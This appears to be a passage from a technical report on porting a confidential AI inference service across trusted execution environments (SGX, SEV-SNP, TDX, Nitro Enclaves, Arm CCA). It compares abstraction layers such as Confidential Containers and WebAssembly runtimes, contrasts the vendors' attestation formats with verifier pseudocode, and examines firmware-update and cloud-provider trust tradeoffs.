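#### Time and random numbers

The TDX module virtualizes the time-stamp counter, the processor's running count of clock ticks. SEV-SNP offers an optional protected counter called Secure TSC. These counters measure elapsed time but do not give the date, so a service still needs a trusted source for the date, such as a server that signs its replies, to check whether a certificate has expired.

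Linux normally collects randomness partly from the timing of hardware events, but the host of a confidential VM can observe or manipulate those events. In a confidential VM, the kernel therefore treats the processor's RDRAND instruction as the only reliable source, on both AMD and Intel. Linux usually tolerates an RDRAND failure, but Lendacky's source file makes a confidential VM halt if the instruction provides no random numbers at startup, because most encryption inside the VM would then be unsafe.

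### Nitro Enclaves bring the untrusted half back

Nitro Enclaves have no network connection or disk, so the programmer has to rewrite the service's input and output again. The service listens on a local channel to the parent, the rented machine that created the enclave. A small program on the parent accepts customers' connections, forwards the traffic, and sends the encrypted weights at startup. The untrusted half of the SGX version did roughly the same job, so the programmer can reuse some of its code. As with SGX, TLS has to end inside the enclave, because otherwise the parent could read the traffic it forwards. Schulze and colleagues note that SGX programs need source changes to run on Nitro.

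The programmer no longer has to mark memory as private or shared, or accept it, because Amazon's hypervisor handles the enclave's memory. The enclave has no sealing key, so it must obtain the decryption key every time it starts. AWS's key management service can release a key only to an enclave whose evidence contains the expected measurements, so the model's owner must replace the old reference values with those of the Nitro image. The encrypted weights can stay the same.

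Random numbers come from Amazon's Nitro security module, and the time comes from the hypervisor, which is already part of the trusted computing base (TCB). A program that calls RDRAND directly will not compile for Amazon's Arm-based servers, because RDRAND is an x86 instruction.

| | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX | Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and disk | OCALLs to the untrusted half | Ordinary system calls, through shared memory | Ordinary system calls, through shared memory | Forwarding program on the parent |
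| Meaning of a set marker bit | No marker; the address decides | Private (shared in vTOM mode) | Shared | No marker for the programmer to set |
| Adding private memory | Enclave accepts the page (SGX2 only) | Request to the hypervisor, then PVALIDATE | Call to the TDX module | Hypervisor assigns it at launch |
| Sealing key | From the processor | From AMD's firmware | None in version 1.5 | None |
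| Time | Host | Protected counter is optional | Counter virtualized by the TDX module | Amazon's hypervisor |
| Random numbers | RDRAND | RDRAND | RDRAND | Nitro security module |

### When the program runs but a guarantee has changed

An unsupported instruction or a missing network connection stops the program, so the programmer notices and fixes it. Other differences cause no error, and the service can pass all its tests with weaker protection than before.

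One example is an input that only one platform measures. Suppose a setting on the kernel's command line, the list of options that Linux receives at startup, decides whether the service saves prompts for debugging. On TDX, one register records the firmware and the VM's initial configuration, and runtime measurement registers record later inputs, including the kernel, its command line and the tables that describe the virtual hardware. If the operator turns on the setting, the evidence changes and a careful client refuses to connect.

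SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement, which covers the memory pages loaded before the VM starts. It covers the command line only if whoever builds the VM includes a hash of the command line in those pages and has the firmware check it. Otherwise, the operator can turn on the setting without changing the measurement. The TDX version has a similar weakness if the client checks the launch register but not the runtime registers.

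SGX always ties a sealing key to either the enclave's measurement or its signer, but SEV-SNP lets the programmer choose which facts about the VM go into the key, using a field in the kernel's definition of the key request (Singh, 2021). If the programmer leaves out the launch measurement, sealing and unsealing still work, but an operator could start a different VM on the same chip, derive the same key and decrypt the sealed file.

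A guarantee can change even between generations of one vendor's chips. Before Ice Lake, Intel's processors protected SGX memory with a tree of hashes whose root stayed inside the chip, so the processor could detect altered or outdated data. Updating the tree takes longer as the memory grows, and Intel dropped the tree when it moved to an encryption engine suited to larger memories. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the newer design does not mitigate integrity and replay attacks, although Intel added measures against some software attacks. Someone with access to the memory hardware might therefore be able to feed the enclave old data. The same enclave runs on both generations with the same measurement.

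In *A case for Unifying Trusted Execution Environments*, Prévost, Aublin and colleagues (2026) propose a software framework that would detect such losses and warn, "Cannot execute this app on this TEE without lowering security". Each platform would add a list of its features to its evidence, such as the size of its protected memory and whether it has monotonic counters, which only increase and so help a program detect old data. The owner of the example model could then refuse to send the key to a platform without the required features. So far this is a proposal in workshop slides, and somebody would still have to decide which features each program needs.

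### CCX runs SGX programs on Arm without source changes

Unlike the port above, CCX, from Schulze and colleagues, keeps SGX's programming model and rebuilds the platform underneath it using Arm's CCA. The programmer recompiles the SGX version of the service with a modified toolchain, without changing the source code. To make this possible, the researchers changed about 6,000 lines of Intel's development kit and 650 lines of the Linux kernel, and added about 4,400 lines of Arm firmware.

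The new firmware code runs in the monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, and does the work that Intel's processor does for SGX. To create an enclave or add memory to one, the operating system calls the monitor instead of running an SGX instruction. Ordinary programs also need to reach the monitor to enter an enclave, but Arm has no instruction that lets them call it directly. CCX therefore configures the processor so that when a program tries to write to a rarely needed performance counter, control passes to the monitor, which carries out the requested SGX operation.

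CCX runs the untrusted half of the program in the ordinary part of the system and the trusted half in the protected memory that CCA normally uses for confidential VMs. It gives each enclave its own granule protection table and makes the enclave's pages accessible only through that table. This keeps out other enclaves and the Realm Management Monitor, so users do not have to trust that firmware.

Schulze and colleagues tested five sample programs from Intel's kit and five open-source SGX applications: a clustering program, an encryption library running in a web server, the SQLite database, a federated learning framework and a data analytics tool. All ten ran without source changes, and the five applications gave the same results as on real SGX hardware.

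These tests ran on an emulator because no CCA hardware was publicly available. Emulators give unreliable timings, so the researchers measured speed on a development board with an older Arm processor that lacks CCA, and imitated the missing features in its firmware. CCX added about 1% to the running time of a standard set of processor benchmarks, excluding two that ran much slower, probably because of the mathematical functions in the SGX kit's own library. The researchers also could not use the board to measure how much CCA's memory encryption slows programs.

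Entering and leaving an enclave took about 17.5 microseconds. If the example service did this once per token, at 100 tokens a second, the crossings would take less than 0.2% of its time. CCX also assigns more protected memory as needed, which avoids a known SGX bottleneck. SGX's protected memory is fixed in size, and when it is full, the system has to move pages in and out, which can halve performance.

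The source code stays the same, but the guarantee changes here too. SGX relies on the processor and its microcode, while CCX relies on the whole Arm monitor. The monitor version the researchers used has about 593,000 lines of code, and they acknowledge that attackers target such firmware more often than microcode. CCX also inherits the side channels of the Arm chip it runs on.

The biggest obstacle for the example service is remote attestation, which CCX does not yet support. Local attestation works, but remote attestation needs keys built into real CCA hardware, and its design is only an outline. The service would compile and run on Arm, but the model's owner could not verify it remotely and so would have no good reason to send it the decryption key.

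## Can a common programming interface hide the differences?

A common interface can spare programmers from rewriting a program for every TEE, but each existing interface covers only a few TEEs, and most target Intel SGX, which is poorly suited to large AI models. Software that lets one program run on several TEEs, or run on one without a rewrite, is called an abstraction layer. CCX reproduces Intel's interface on Arm chips. Other projects define an interface that belongs to no chip maker, or reuse one that programmers already know, such as Linux containers.

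### GlobalPlatform's standard for phones

The one formal standard for programming TEEs comes from GlobalPlatform, an industry association that publishes specifications for secure chips. Phone developers needed it even for devices that shared a hardware design. *Open-TEE* (McGillion, Dettenborn et al., 2015) explains that a program for one TrustZone device generally would not run on another, because vendors put different operating systems in the secure world.

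GlobalPlatform's standard divides an application into two parts and specifies a set of C functions for each. In a film player, for example, an ordinary "client application" opens the file and draws the window, while a "trusted application" inside the TEE decrypts the video. The client application uses the TEE Client API to open a session with a trusted application, which it identifies by a fixed number, and send it commands. The TEE Internal Core API gives the trusted application encryption, secure storage and a clock. GlobalPlatform's *TEE Internal Core API Specification* dates from December 2011, and its newest version adds optional algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. A separate extension makes the TEE perform safety checks that developers of trusted applications often omit by mistake.

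Open-TEE is an imitation TEE that runs as ordinary Linux software. It offers no hardware protection, but developers can use it to write and debug trusted applications with familiar tools before moving them to a real device. The researchers ran a 284-line trusted application, which used nine of the standard's functions, on TrustZone hardware with a commercial secure operating system. They also asked 11 experienced developers to rate the ease of use of their usual tools and then of Open-TEE, and the average scores were 52 and 74 out of 100. One small program is weak evidence of portability, and the researchers had no information on how closely commercial TEEs follow the standard.

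*On Making Emerging Trusted Execution Environments Accessible to Developers* (Nyman, McGillion and Asokan, 2015) explores how to provide the same functions on hardware that has no secure world. Its targets include TrustLite, a research design for very small devices such as medical implants, and TyTAN, a system based on it. On a phone, the secure world's operating system provides storage and encryption to every trusted application. TyTAN treats its operating system as untrusted, so something else has to provide these functions. Copying them into each trusted program would waste scarce memory, so the paper proposes a separate protected task that all the programs share.

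GlobalPlatform and TyTAN also identify programs differently. GlobalPlatform gives a trusted application a number that can stay the same after an update. TyTAN addresses a program by the hash of its code, so updating one program requires updating every program that sends it messages.

On SGX, the storage function has to interrupt the enclave and hand the encrypted data to an ordinary thread outside, which writes it to disk. The programmer makes one function call and doesn't see the exit from the enclave or the return to it.

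Nyman and colleagues had not finished a port when they described their work, but their attempt exposed a problem that every later layer has had to solve. A standard list of functions depends on trusted software to carry them out, and the platforms differ in where that software runs.

GlobalPlatform's standard is still used mostly in phones and embedded devices. OP-TEE, a widely used open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world, supports it, according to OP-TEE's *GlobalPlatform API* documentation. In June 2026, GlobalPlatform took over the PSA Certified APIs, which give developers of connected devices a standard way to use cryptography, secure storage and attestation.

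### Development kits

Open Enclave SDK, originally from Microsoft, provides shared functions for both servers and small devices. The programmer still divides the application into trusted and untrusted parts, but calls Open Enclave's functions instead of Intel's. The SDK implements these functions separately for SGX and TrustZone, and selects the right version when the programmer compiles or runs the application.

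Google's Asylo tried to make the division unnecessary. It supplied the standard C and C++ libraries inside the enclave, so programmers could compile whole databases such as Redis and SQLite with few or no changes. In 2018, Google Cloud promised that developers would soon only have to copy an existing program into Asylo's container, "specify the backend, rebuild, and run". But SGX was the only TEE that Asylo ever supported, and its only other backend was a simulator.

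Teaclave, a project of the Apache Software Foundation, offers kits for Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It also has an experimental kit for Java. According to the project, each kit targets a particular TEE and is developed independently. A programmer can therefore use Rust on both SGX and TrustZone, but has no single interface to both.

Developers who use a common interface such as Open Enclave or Asylo must still load and attest each enclave and set up shared keys and secure connections, according to Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues (2022) in *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs*. Their framework handles these steps for applications spread across SGX, TrustZone and Sancus, an open research processor for small devices. To include TrustZone, the researchers had to design an attestation scheme for it.

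### Library operating systems and converted containers

A library operating system lets programmers keep their existing Linux program. Such a program normally opens a file by making a system call to the Linux kernel. Gramine, for example, reimplements these calls in a library inside the enclave. The library handles some calls itself and passes others to the host, then checks the host's results against its own records. These checks defend against Iago attacks, in which a malicious host returns false results to trick the program. A manifest file specifies how the program may interact with anything outside the enclave, and a separate tool converts ordinary container images to run on SGX.

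SCONE works one step earlier, in the C library through which most Linux programs make system calls. Its modified library encrypts data before writing it to files, protects network connections with TLS and forwards the remaining calls to the host. In the example service, SCONE could have encrypted the stray debugging log that exposed customers' prompts.

Both layers have to imitate Linux closely enough for programs to run as they would on Linux itself. According to Gramine's documentation, it implements only the most important subset of Linux, which is enough to run portable programs that do not depend on particular hardware.

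### Containers inside confidential VMs

Confidential Containers (CoCo) gives each container a small confidential VM with a real Linux kernel, so it doesn't have to imitate Linux. It grew out of Kata Containers, which already ran containers in lightweight VMs for stronger isolation. CoCo connects to Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many servers. The operator asks Kubernetes to run a container as usual, and CoCo starts the VM and delivers the container's secrets. Michaud and colleagues list SGX, AMD SEV, Intel TDX and IBM Secure Execution as supported platforms.

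Constellation, from the German company Edgeless Systems, protects more of the system. It runs every Kubernetes server, including the ones that manage the cluster, inside a confidential VM on AMD or Intel chips, and encrypts the network traffic and disks. This protects Kubernetes' own secrets and lets many applications share one enclave, but the TEE no longer separates those applications from each other, which matters if they belong to different customers.

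The open-source toolkit nitriding includes a forwarding program that lets unmodified Linux programs in AWS Nitro Enclaves reach the internet. Anjuna's commercial product Seaglass runs unmodified containers on Nitro, SGX and SEV.

### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact format for compiled programs that is not tied to any particular processor. Programmers compile C, Rust or another language into it, and a program called a runtime executes the result. Developers support a new TEE by porting the runtime, and the application file can stay the same. The application starts with no access to outside resources, but it can get access to specific ones, such as files, clocks and random numbers, through a companion interface called WASI.

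TWINE, from 2021, puts a small WebAssembly runtime inside an SGX enclave. The programmer compiles the WebAssembly file to machine code before loading it, which saves memory because the enclave needs no compiler or interpreter. WaTZ does the same on TrustZone, but it required a change to OP-TEE, which did not let trusted applications mark memory as executable. Enarx supports SGX and SEV with a small kernel under the runtime, and Veracruz targets Nitro Enclaves and Arm CCA.

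The TEE shields the program from the host, and the WebAssembly runtime also confines the program, so a compromised program cannot easily take over the rest of the enclave.

*WebAssembly as an Abstraction for Secure and Efficient Computing* (Ménétrey, 2024) offers the most direct evidence that a common programming interface can hide the differences. The dissertation, by a developer of TWINE and WaTZ, presents a messaging system in which the same application runs on different processor architectures and the two sides attest each other. However, a messaging system needs far less memory and specialized hardware than a language model.

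### Eighteen layers compared

In December 2025, Michaud and colleagues compared 18 abstraction layers. They asked whether each layer accepts several kinds of input, such as source code or container images, makes deployment easier, and adds security of its own. For portability, they checked whether each layer supports several TEEs, covers both process and VM designs, and runs on several instruction sets.

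Nine of the 18 layers support a single TEE and seven support two. Seaglass supports three, and CoCo has the widest coverage, with four. Counting the same table by TEE shows where developers have put their effort:

| TEE | Layers that support it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 12 |
| AMD SEV | 6 |
| Intel TDX | 4 |
| Arm TrustZone | 3 |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | 3 |
| Arm CCA | 1 (Veracruz) |
| IBM Secure Execution | 1 (CoCo) |
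| Keystone, Penglai and RISC-V CoVE | 0 |

Only CoCo, Constellation and Google's research project Oak cover both SEV and TDX, the two designs that a cloud customer with a large model is most likely to want. Some of the survey's counts are also generous. It credits Teaclave with two TEEs, though Teaclave covers them with separate kits. It credits Gramine with TDX because researchers have ported Gramine to it, but Gramine's documentation lists only SGX and ordinary, unprotected Linux.

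Michaud and colleagues consider WebAssembly the most promising approach. One WebAssembly file can run on every instruction set, whereas developers usually have to build and test a separate container image for each. The runtimes are small enough for process TEEs, and programmers can test the same file on a laptop without special hardware. The researchers think development kits are mostly irrelevant for applications that do not specifically target a TEE.

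The argument for WebAssembly rests more on the format's potential than on what its existing layers deliver. No WebAssembly layer in the survey supports more than two TEEs. The only layers that at least partly meet every criterion are CoCo and Seaglass, which are both based on containers. Michaud and colleagues themselves recommend containers for complex applications and public clouds, because WebAssembly still lacks features that such applications need.

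The survey leaves attestation out of scope, so a layer's score shows where a program can run but not whether a customer can verify it there. It also excludes TEEs on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform most of the computation in AI workloads, on the grounds that these TEEs are still in early research or limited to specialized uses.

### Which layers still have maintainers?

Several of the layers have few maintainers or none. Asylo's code last changed in April 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software. Teaclave began as a general framework for running small functions inside TEEs, but the project set that framework aside two years after the framework's last code change to concentrate on the kits (Apache Teaclave, 2025). Chen reports in *Announcing Apache Teaclave™ TrustZone SDK 0.10.0* that the TrustZone kit is active. The project's download page lists no release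 for the SGX kit.

Enarx, once the most ambitious WebAssembly layer, has slowed down. The version that Michaud and colleagues examined dates from January 2023. Linux Foundation's *Enarx*, an automated assessment, gives the project a health score of 45 out of 100 ("Concerning") and finds only two active maintainers who can approve changes, though it still classes the project as active. TWINE is in a safer position because its code is now part of WAMR, a general WebAssembly runtime.

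Gramine released version 1.9 in June 2025. The Linux Foundation's directory of consortium projects, *Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC)*, still lists Gramine, Open Enclave, Occlum (another library operating system for SGX), Enarx and Veracruz. Enarx's score shows that a listing is weak evidence that a project is maintained.

The software beneath a layer can also lose support from its maintainers. WaTZ and Teaclave's TrustZone kit both depend on OP-TEE. OP-TEE's core maintainers announced that they could no longer give the project as much time, dropped the release planned for July 17, 2026, and asked for new maintainers.

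### What a layer costs

A layer's code runs inside the enclave, so it adds to the trusted computing base (TCB). Open Enclave SDK's changelog lists fixes for flaws in such code. In one, functions for network connections could leak the enclave's memory to the host. In another, the host could corrupt the enclave's memory by changing the stated size of a piece of data while the enclave was copying it. An application programmer could have made the same mistakes, and fixing a shared layer helps everyone who updates it, but a flaw there also affects every application that uses the layer.

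Layers usually add some delay or use more memory, and they can subtly change a program's behavior. Michaud and colleagues give SCONE's replacement C library as an example. A program may behave slightly differently with it, and the developer may need SGX hardware to reproduce the problem. CoCo avoids this risk because the container keeps its own C library and runs on a real Linux kernel.

A layer also needs a rule for when one TEE lacks a feature that another provides. If it offers only the features they share, programs lose the stronger protections. If it substitutes software for missing hardware, programs keep running with weaker protection. Automatic deployment makes this worse, because software such as Kubernetes could move a program to a weaker TEE without notifying anyone. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each application carry a list of required features, so that the layer can refuse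 to run it where any are missing. Prévost and colleagues propose a framework for detecting such losses. It would be based on Asterinas, a small operating system written in Rust that already supports TDX, but they ask on one slide whether the result would just be an "N+1 Framework", another addition to the existing ones.

Finally, the application depends on the layer. A program written for Asylo's functions has to be changed to run without Asylo, but a standard container image can run without CoCo, so its owner loses less if the CoCo project stops.

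### Which approach suits AI inference?

An AI company typically serves a large language model with a Python program that calls compiled mathematical libraries and a GPU driver. The program needs tens or hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and its developers update it often.

Development kits fit this software badly because they are designed for trusted code written in C, C++ or Rust. Teaclave's original framework could run Python functions, but the project set that part aside.

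Gramine, a library operating system, can run an existing Python program, so it is reasonable for a small model that runs entirely on the processor. GPUs are harder to support because SGX blocks them from reading enclave memory, as Nyman and colleagues note. The program therefore has to encrypt its data before passing it through unprotected memory. GPU drivers also control specific hardware, while Gramine aims to support hardware-independent programs.

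To use WebAssembly, developers would have to recompile the Python interpreter and its libraries, and the runtime would need a way to reach the GPU. WebAssembly also originally used 32-bit addresses, which limit a program to 4 gigabytes of memory, too little even for an 8-billion-parameter model. A major release in September 2025 added 64-bit addresses, but each trusted runtime still has to adopt them. WebAssembly is better suited to small parts of an AI service, such as an untrusted plug-in that the model calls, because the runtime confines the code.

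Containers inside confidential VMs are therefore the best choice for most AI inference. The company can keep its Python container, use as much memory as the VM has, and load a normal GPU driver into the VM's Linux kernel. CoCo also supports both AMD and Intel servers. The drawback is a much larger TCB, which includes the Linux kernel, the driver and the Python libraries. This is hard to avoid for a large model, because the service needs most of that software anyway.

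CoCo hides how each platform starts a confidential VM, but it does not make their protections equal or cover Nitro Enclaves. Michaud and colleagues describe existing GPU TEEs as fragmented and incompatible too. If a TEE cannot set up a secure connection to the GPU, they say a common layer could use the GPU without protection, block it, or simulate one in software. Simulation would be far too slow for a large model, and an unprotected GPU would expose the prompts. A service that promises privacy should therefore refuse to start on such a machine, even though the same container would run there without an error.

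## Why does each platform need its own attestation check?

A verifier needs separate code for each platform because each chip maker signs different facts, arranges them differently and uses keys that only its own certificates authenticate. Confidential Containers can start the same chatbot on an AMD or an Intel server, but the client still receives evidence in AMD's or Intel's format. Cloud providers add their own differences, so even two servers with the same processor may need different checks.

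### An SEV-SNP report beside a TDX quote

AMD calls its evidence an attestation report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines it as a fixed block of 1,184 bytes, of which the security processor signs the first 672. Intel calls its equivalent a quote. According to Intel, a version 4 quote starts with 632 bytes of signed content, followed by a variable-length section containing the signature and the certificates needed to check it.

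| | SEV-SNP report | TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Firmware on AMD's security processor | The quoting enclave, an SGX enclave on the same machine |
| Signing key | Derived from a secret in the chip, or from a seed that AMD keeps for the cloud provider | Generated by the quoting enclave and certified through a second key |
| Launch measurement | `MEASUREMENT`, a hash of the memory loaded before the start | `MRTD`, a hash of the VM's initial contents |
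| Run-time registers | None | Four, `RTMR0` to `RTMR3` |
| Client's random value | `REPORT_DATA`, 64 bytes | `REPORTDATA`, 64 bytes |
| Vendor's trusted software | Version numbers only | Version numbers and a hash of the TDX module |
| Patch level | Four or five version numbers packed into 8 bytes | Sixteen version numbers, one byte each |
| Debugging allowed | Bit 19 of the VM's policy | Bit 0 of the VM's attributes |

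AMD derives the usual signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from the chip's secret and the firmware's version numbers. Firmware can calculate the key for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore cannot sign reports that claim a newer version. But each security update gives the chip a new key, so the verifier needs a new certificate.

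A cloud provider can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD derives from a seed reserved for that provider. The host can also switch off signing with the chip's keys. The report then has zeros where the signature should be, and a verifier has to reject it.

Intel's chain is longer, and the verifier has to follow every link. *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, by Christer and Rezabek, describes the steps. The processor first produces a local report, protected by a code that only software on the same machine can check. The quoting enclave checks that code and replaces it with a signature that anyone can verify. A second enclave signs the quoting enclave's key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel's certificates authenticate the PCK.

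Both vendors' launch measurements are 48-byte hashes, but TDX can go on measuring after the VM starts. Software adds an item *x* to a run-time register with this rule:

`RTMR_new = SHA384(RTMR_old || x)`

The two bars mean that the old value and the new item are joined before hashing. Software can add items to the register but cannot erase them, and adding the same items in a different order produces a different result. Nobody can recover the items from the final hash, so the VM also supplies an event log. The verifier recomputes the hash from the log and compares it with the signed register value. The two will not match if the log has been altered.

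By convention, the first three registers record startup inputs such as the kernel, and the fourth is free for applications. The chatbot could use the fourth to record a hash of the model's weights once they are in memory. On SEV-SNP, the developer has to either include such a hash in the launch measurement or run a virtual TPM, a software version of a trusted platform module. The virtual TPM can run inside the VM at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so that the launch measurement covers it. The verifier then has to check evidence from the virtual TPM as well as the launch measurement.

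Both formats have a 64-byte field for the client's random value, or nonce, and neither platform interprets the field's contents. The chatbot can hash the nonce together with its own TLS key, using a function with a 64-byte result, and put that result in either field.

The platforms differ most in how they report patch levels. AMD's version numbers cover the microcode and parts of the security processor's software, but their layout depends on the chip. On the server chips codenamed Milan and Genoa, the lowest byte holds the bootloader's version and the next byte holds the version of the security processor's operating system. On the newer Turin chips, AMD put another component in the lowest byte and moved these two up by one. A verifier that applied the old layout to a Turin report would read the bootloader's version as the operating system's.

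Intel's sixteen numbers mean little by themselves, so the verifier looks them up in a list that Intel signs and updates. The lookup returns a status such as "out of date" or "revoked", and the relying party decides which statuses to accept, whereas with AMD's report it sets the minimum for each component.

The formats also change within one vendor's product line. According to Google's *Releases* notes for its verification library, a later revision of AMD's specification added two fields that describe security mitigations. In a GitHub (2025) discussion, a developer warned that machines with version 5 of the report "will fail to parse attestation reports" without an updated library. An operator can therefore break attestation by installing new firmware before updating the verifier.

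#### Arm CCA and Nitro

Arm CCA splits its evidence into two signed tokens. A platform token describes the chip and its firmware, and a realm token describes the confidential VM. The platform token contains a hash of the key that signs the realm token, which ties the two together. Much like TDX, CCA has one launch measurement and four run-time registers. It also has a 64-byte field for the client's value.

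In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues modeled both CCA and TDX mathematically, from key provisioning to the attestation protocol. When they included TDX's initialization, TDX's integrity, freshness and secrecy properties no longer held for the TCB that Intel claims. Earlier models could not have revealed this because they covered only the protocol. A verifier can therefore check every link in a quote correctly and still depend on components outside Intel's stated TCB.

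For Nitro Enclaves, Amazon signs a document with separate fields for the nonce and the application's own data. Some of the document's numbered registers cover the enclave image, the kernel and the application. Others identify the rented parent machine and the access role that the customer gave it, information that AMD and Intel chips have no access to. The document doesn't include a patch level for Amazon's hypervisor, so the client relies on Amazon to keep the hypervisor up to date.

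### The checks in pseudocode

In the code below, `require` refuses the connection if a condition is false. `policy` holds the relying party's reference values and minimum versions, and `bound` is the 64-byte hash of the client's nonce and the enclave's TLS key.

```
verify_snp(report, bound, policy):
  require report.version in policy.known_versions
  require report.signing_key is VCEK or VLEK
  cert = AMD's certificate for that key and report.REPORTED_TCB
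  require cert leads to AMD's root and is not revoked
  require cert's versions == report.REPORTED_TCB
  require signature over bytes 0-671 is valid
  require report.REPORT_DATA == bound
  require report.POLICY.DEBUG == 0
  require report.VMPL == policy.privilege_level
  require report.MEASUREMENT in policy.launch_hashes
  layout = version layout for this chip family
  for each component in layout:
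    require report.REPORTED_TCB[component] >= policy.minimum[component]

verify_tdx(quote, event_log, bound, policy):
  require quote.version in policy.known_versions
  require quote.tee_type == TDX
  require PCK certificate leads to Intel's root and is not revoked
  require PCK's signature on the quoting enclave's report is valid
  require that report contains the hash of the attestation key
  require the quoting enclave matches Intel's published identity
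  require attestation key's signature on the quote is valid
  require quote.REPORTDATA == bound
  require bits 0-7 of quote.TDATTRIBUTES == 0
  require quote.MRTD in policy.firmware_hashes
  require replay(event_log) == quote.RTMR0..RTMR3
  require every event in event_log is allowed
  verdict = look up quote's and PCK certificate's versions
            in Intel's signed list
  require verdict in policy.accepted_verdicts

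verify_cca(platform, realm, bound, policy):
  require platform's signature leads to an approved manufacturer
  require platform.challenge == hash(realm.public_key)
  require realm's signature is valid under realm.public_key
  require realm.challenge == bound
  require platform is in its secured state
  require every firmware component in platform is approved
  require realm's launch and run-time measurements are approved

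verify_nitro(document, nonce, tls_key, policy):
  require certificate leads to Amazon's Nitro root and is in date
  require document's signature is valid
  require document.nonce == nonce
  require document.public_key == tls_key
  require document.PCR0..PCR2 == policy.image_hashes
```

The SEV-SNP code compares each version number separately. If it compared all 8 bytes as a single large number, a high microcode version could hide outdated firmware. Such checks are easy to get wrong. For example, auditors found a patch-level error in WhatsApp's private AI system.

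Intel's intermediate verdicts require judgment. "Configuration needed" means the software is current but a hardware setting may leave the VM exposed. "Software hardening needed" means only a change inside the VM can fix certain vulnerabilities, so the verifier has to know whether this build includes the change. Under Intel's strictest policy, the verifier accepts only a clean result based on unexpired lists. A relying party that accepts anything less has to write and maintain its own rules.

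### Linux unified the request but not the report

Programs in a confidential VM used to need different code for each platform even to request attestation evidence. AMD's Linux driver had its own device file and commands, and developers had begun to add another set for TDX. Linux 6.7 introduced a shared interface called configfs-tsm.

To request evidence, a program creates a directory under `/sys/kernel/config/tsm/report`. It writes up to 64 bytes, such as the hash of the nonce and TLS key, to a file called `inblob`, then reads the evidence from `outblob`. A file called `provider` gives the format, for example `sev_guest` or `tdx_guest`. A counter lets the program detect whether another program has changed the request.

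Torvalds's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.7'* quotes Dan Williams, the Intel engineer who maintains the interface, on its origins. Williams wrote that all vendors would ideally share a standard report format, but each had invented its own, and AMD's SEV-SNP came first with a custom device. He expected Arm and RISC-V to add more devices and commands. People involved in the standards work had told him it was unlikely to finish soon, so he proposed that Linux accept the different formats until then.

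Williams was blunter in the patch itself, writing that inventing a new interface for each vendor and each function was at best "an abdication of the kernel's responsibility" (quoted in Sathyanarayanan, 2023). He partly wanted to make the vendors' engineers discuss their differences. The design also allows for a standard format, which `outblob` could return under a new provider name. Standards bodies have since defined common formats for evidence and results, but a verifier still has to handle the vendors' own formats.

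The platforms also behave differently behind the shared interface. AMD's driver gets its report from the security processor. Intel's driver has to go through the host to get a signature from the quoting enclave, which usually takes a few seconds, and it times out after 30 seconds.

Linux 6.10 added files for attestation evidence from the service module that can run with more privilege than the operating system in an SEV-SNP VM. A client can request a report on all of the module's services, such as a virtual TPM, or on just one. The evidence includes a manifest that describes the services in its own format.

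The `provider` name no longer always identifies the format. According to the Linux kernel's description of the interface, some TDX platforms now produce quotes as CBOR Web Tokens, a compact standard format, under the same provider name as older quotes. Software is supposed to recognize the new quotes by their size, which exceeds 8 kilobytes.

### A firmware update

In a hypothetical example, a company runs its chatbot on 1,000 SEV-SNP servers with firmware at security version 20. AMD announces a flaw in version 20 that lets a hypervisor read a confidential VM's memory, and releases version 21. A week later, the company has installed version 21 on 600 servers but is still testing it on 100 of them.

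AMD's design allows such a trial because the host can install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Until the host commits to the update, the security processor signs reports with a key for the old version. The 100 test servers therefore still appear to run version 20, and only 500 servers can prove they run version 21.

If the verifier keeps its minimum at 20, all 1,000 servers pass, including 400 on which a dishonest host could read users' prompts. If it raises the minimum to 21, only 500 pass. A service that needs 750 servers at its busiest hour would then have to refuse a third of its users.

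The company could compromise by accepting version 20 until a fixed date and sending customers with the most sensitive data to patched servers. An honest operator could then keep its service running while it updates. But during the same grace period, a dishonest operator could deliberately leave a server on version 20 and direct chosen users to it, and the client could not tell this from an ordinary delay.

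Even after the host commits, it can tell the firmware to keep reporting the older version for a while, which gives customers time to fetch the certificate for the new key. Patched servers may therefore look unpatched, although the firmware will not report a version newer than the one installed. A company that raises its minimum accepted version too early could lock out servers that are already patched.

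The host can update the firmware without stopping a running VM, but if someone exploited the flaw before the update, the decryption key for the model's weights may already have leaked. AMD's report includes the firmware version at the VM's launch, so a cautious verifier can check that too and require a restart. Intel has a separate verdict for this case, "TD relaunch advised" (a TD is a TDX confidential VM), and leaves the relying party to decide whether to replace any secrets.

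On a TDX fleet, Intel's list could force the choice. Once Intel marks the old version as out of date, any verifier that fetches the new list gets a different verdict for every unpatched server. The company can delay this by supplying a saved copy of the old list, because Intel's library reports an expired list separately from the verdict. The verifier can also check whether a server has the fixes for a given security advisory, so the company can tolerate minor flaws and reject serious ones.

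### What the cloud providers control

In principle, a customer using a confidential VM has to trust the chip maker but not the cloud provider. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt et al., 2025) examines whether this holds at the three largest providers, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It evaluates four confidential VM products and one container product using twelve questions about how a VM proves its identity, what its measurements cover and which components a customer can verify.

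They counted a component as verifiable only if the hardware measures it and the customer can reproduce the measurement, which normally requires published source code. They left out Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware maker and the cloud provider, so a customer cannot exclude the provider from the TCB. They also left out TDX on Azure, which was only a preview at the time.

| Product | How the customer gets hardware evidence | What the customer cannot verify |
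|---|---|---|
| Azure VM, SEV-SNP | From a copy that Azure's software saves at startup | Closed firmware and a closed layer between the VM and the hardware |
| Azure containers, SEV-SNP | Directly | The closed VM image that enforces the rules for containers |
| AWS VM, SEV-SNP | Directly | The operating system, which the launch measurement leaves out |
| Google VM, SEV-SNP | Directly | Closed firmware, and the operating system |
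| Google VM, TDX | Directly | Closed firmware, which also records the run-time measurements |

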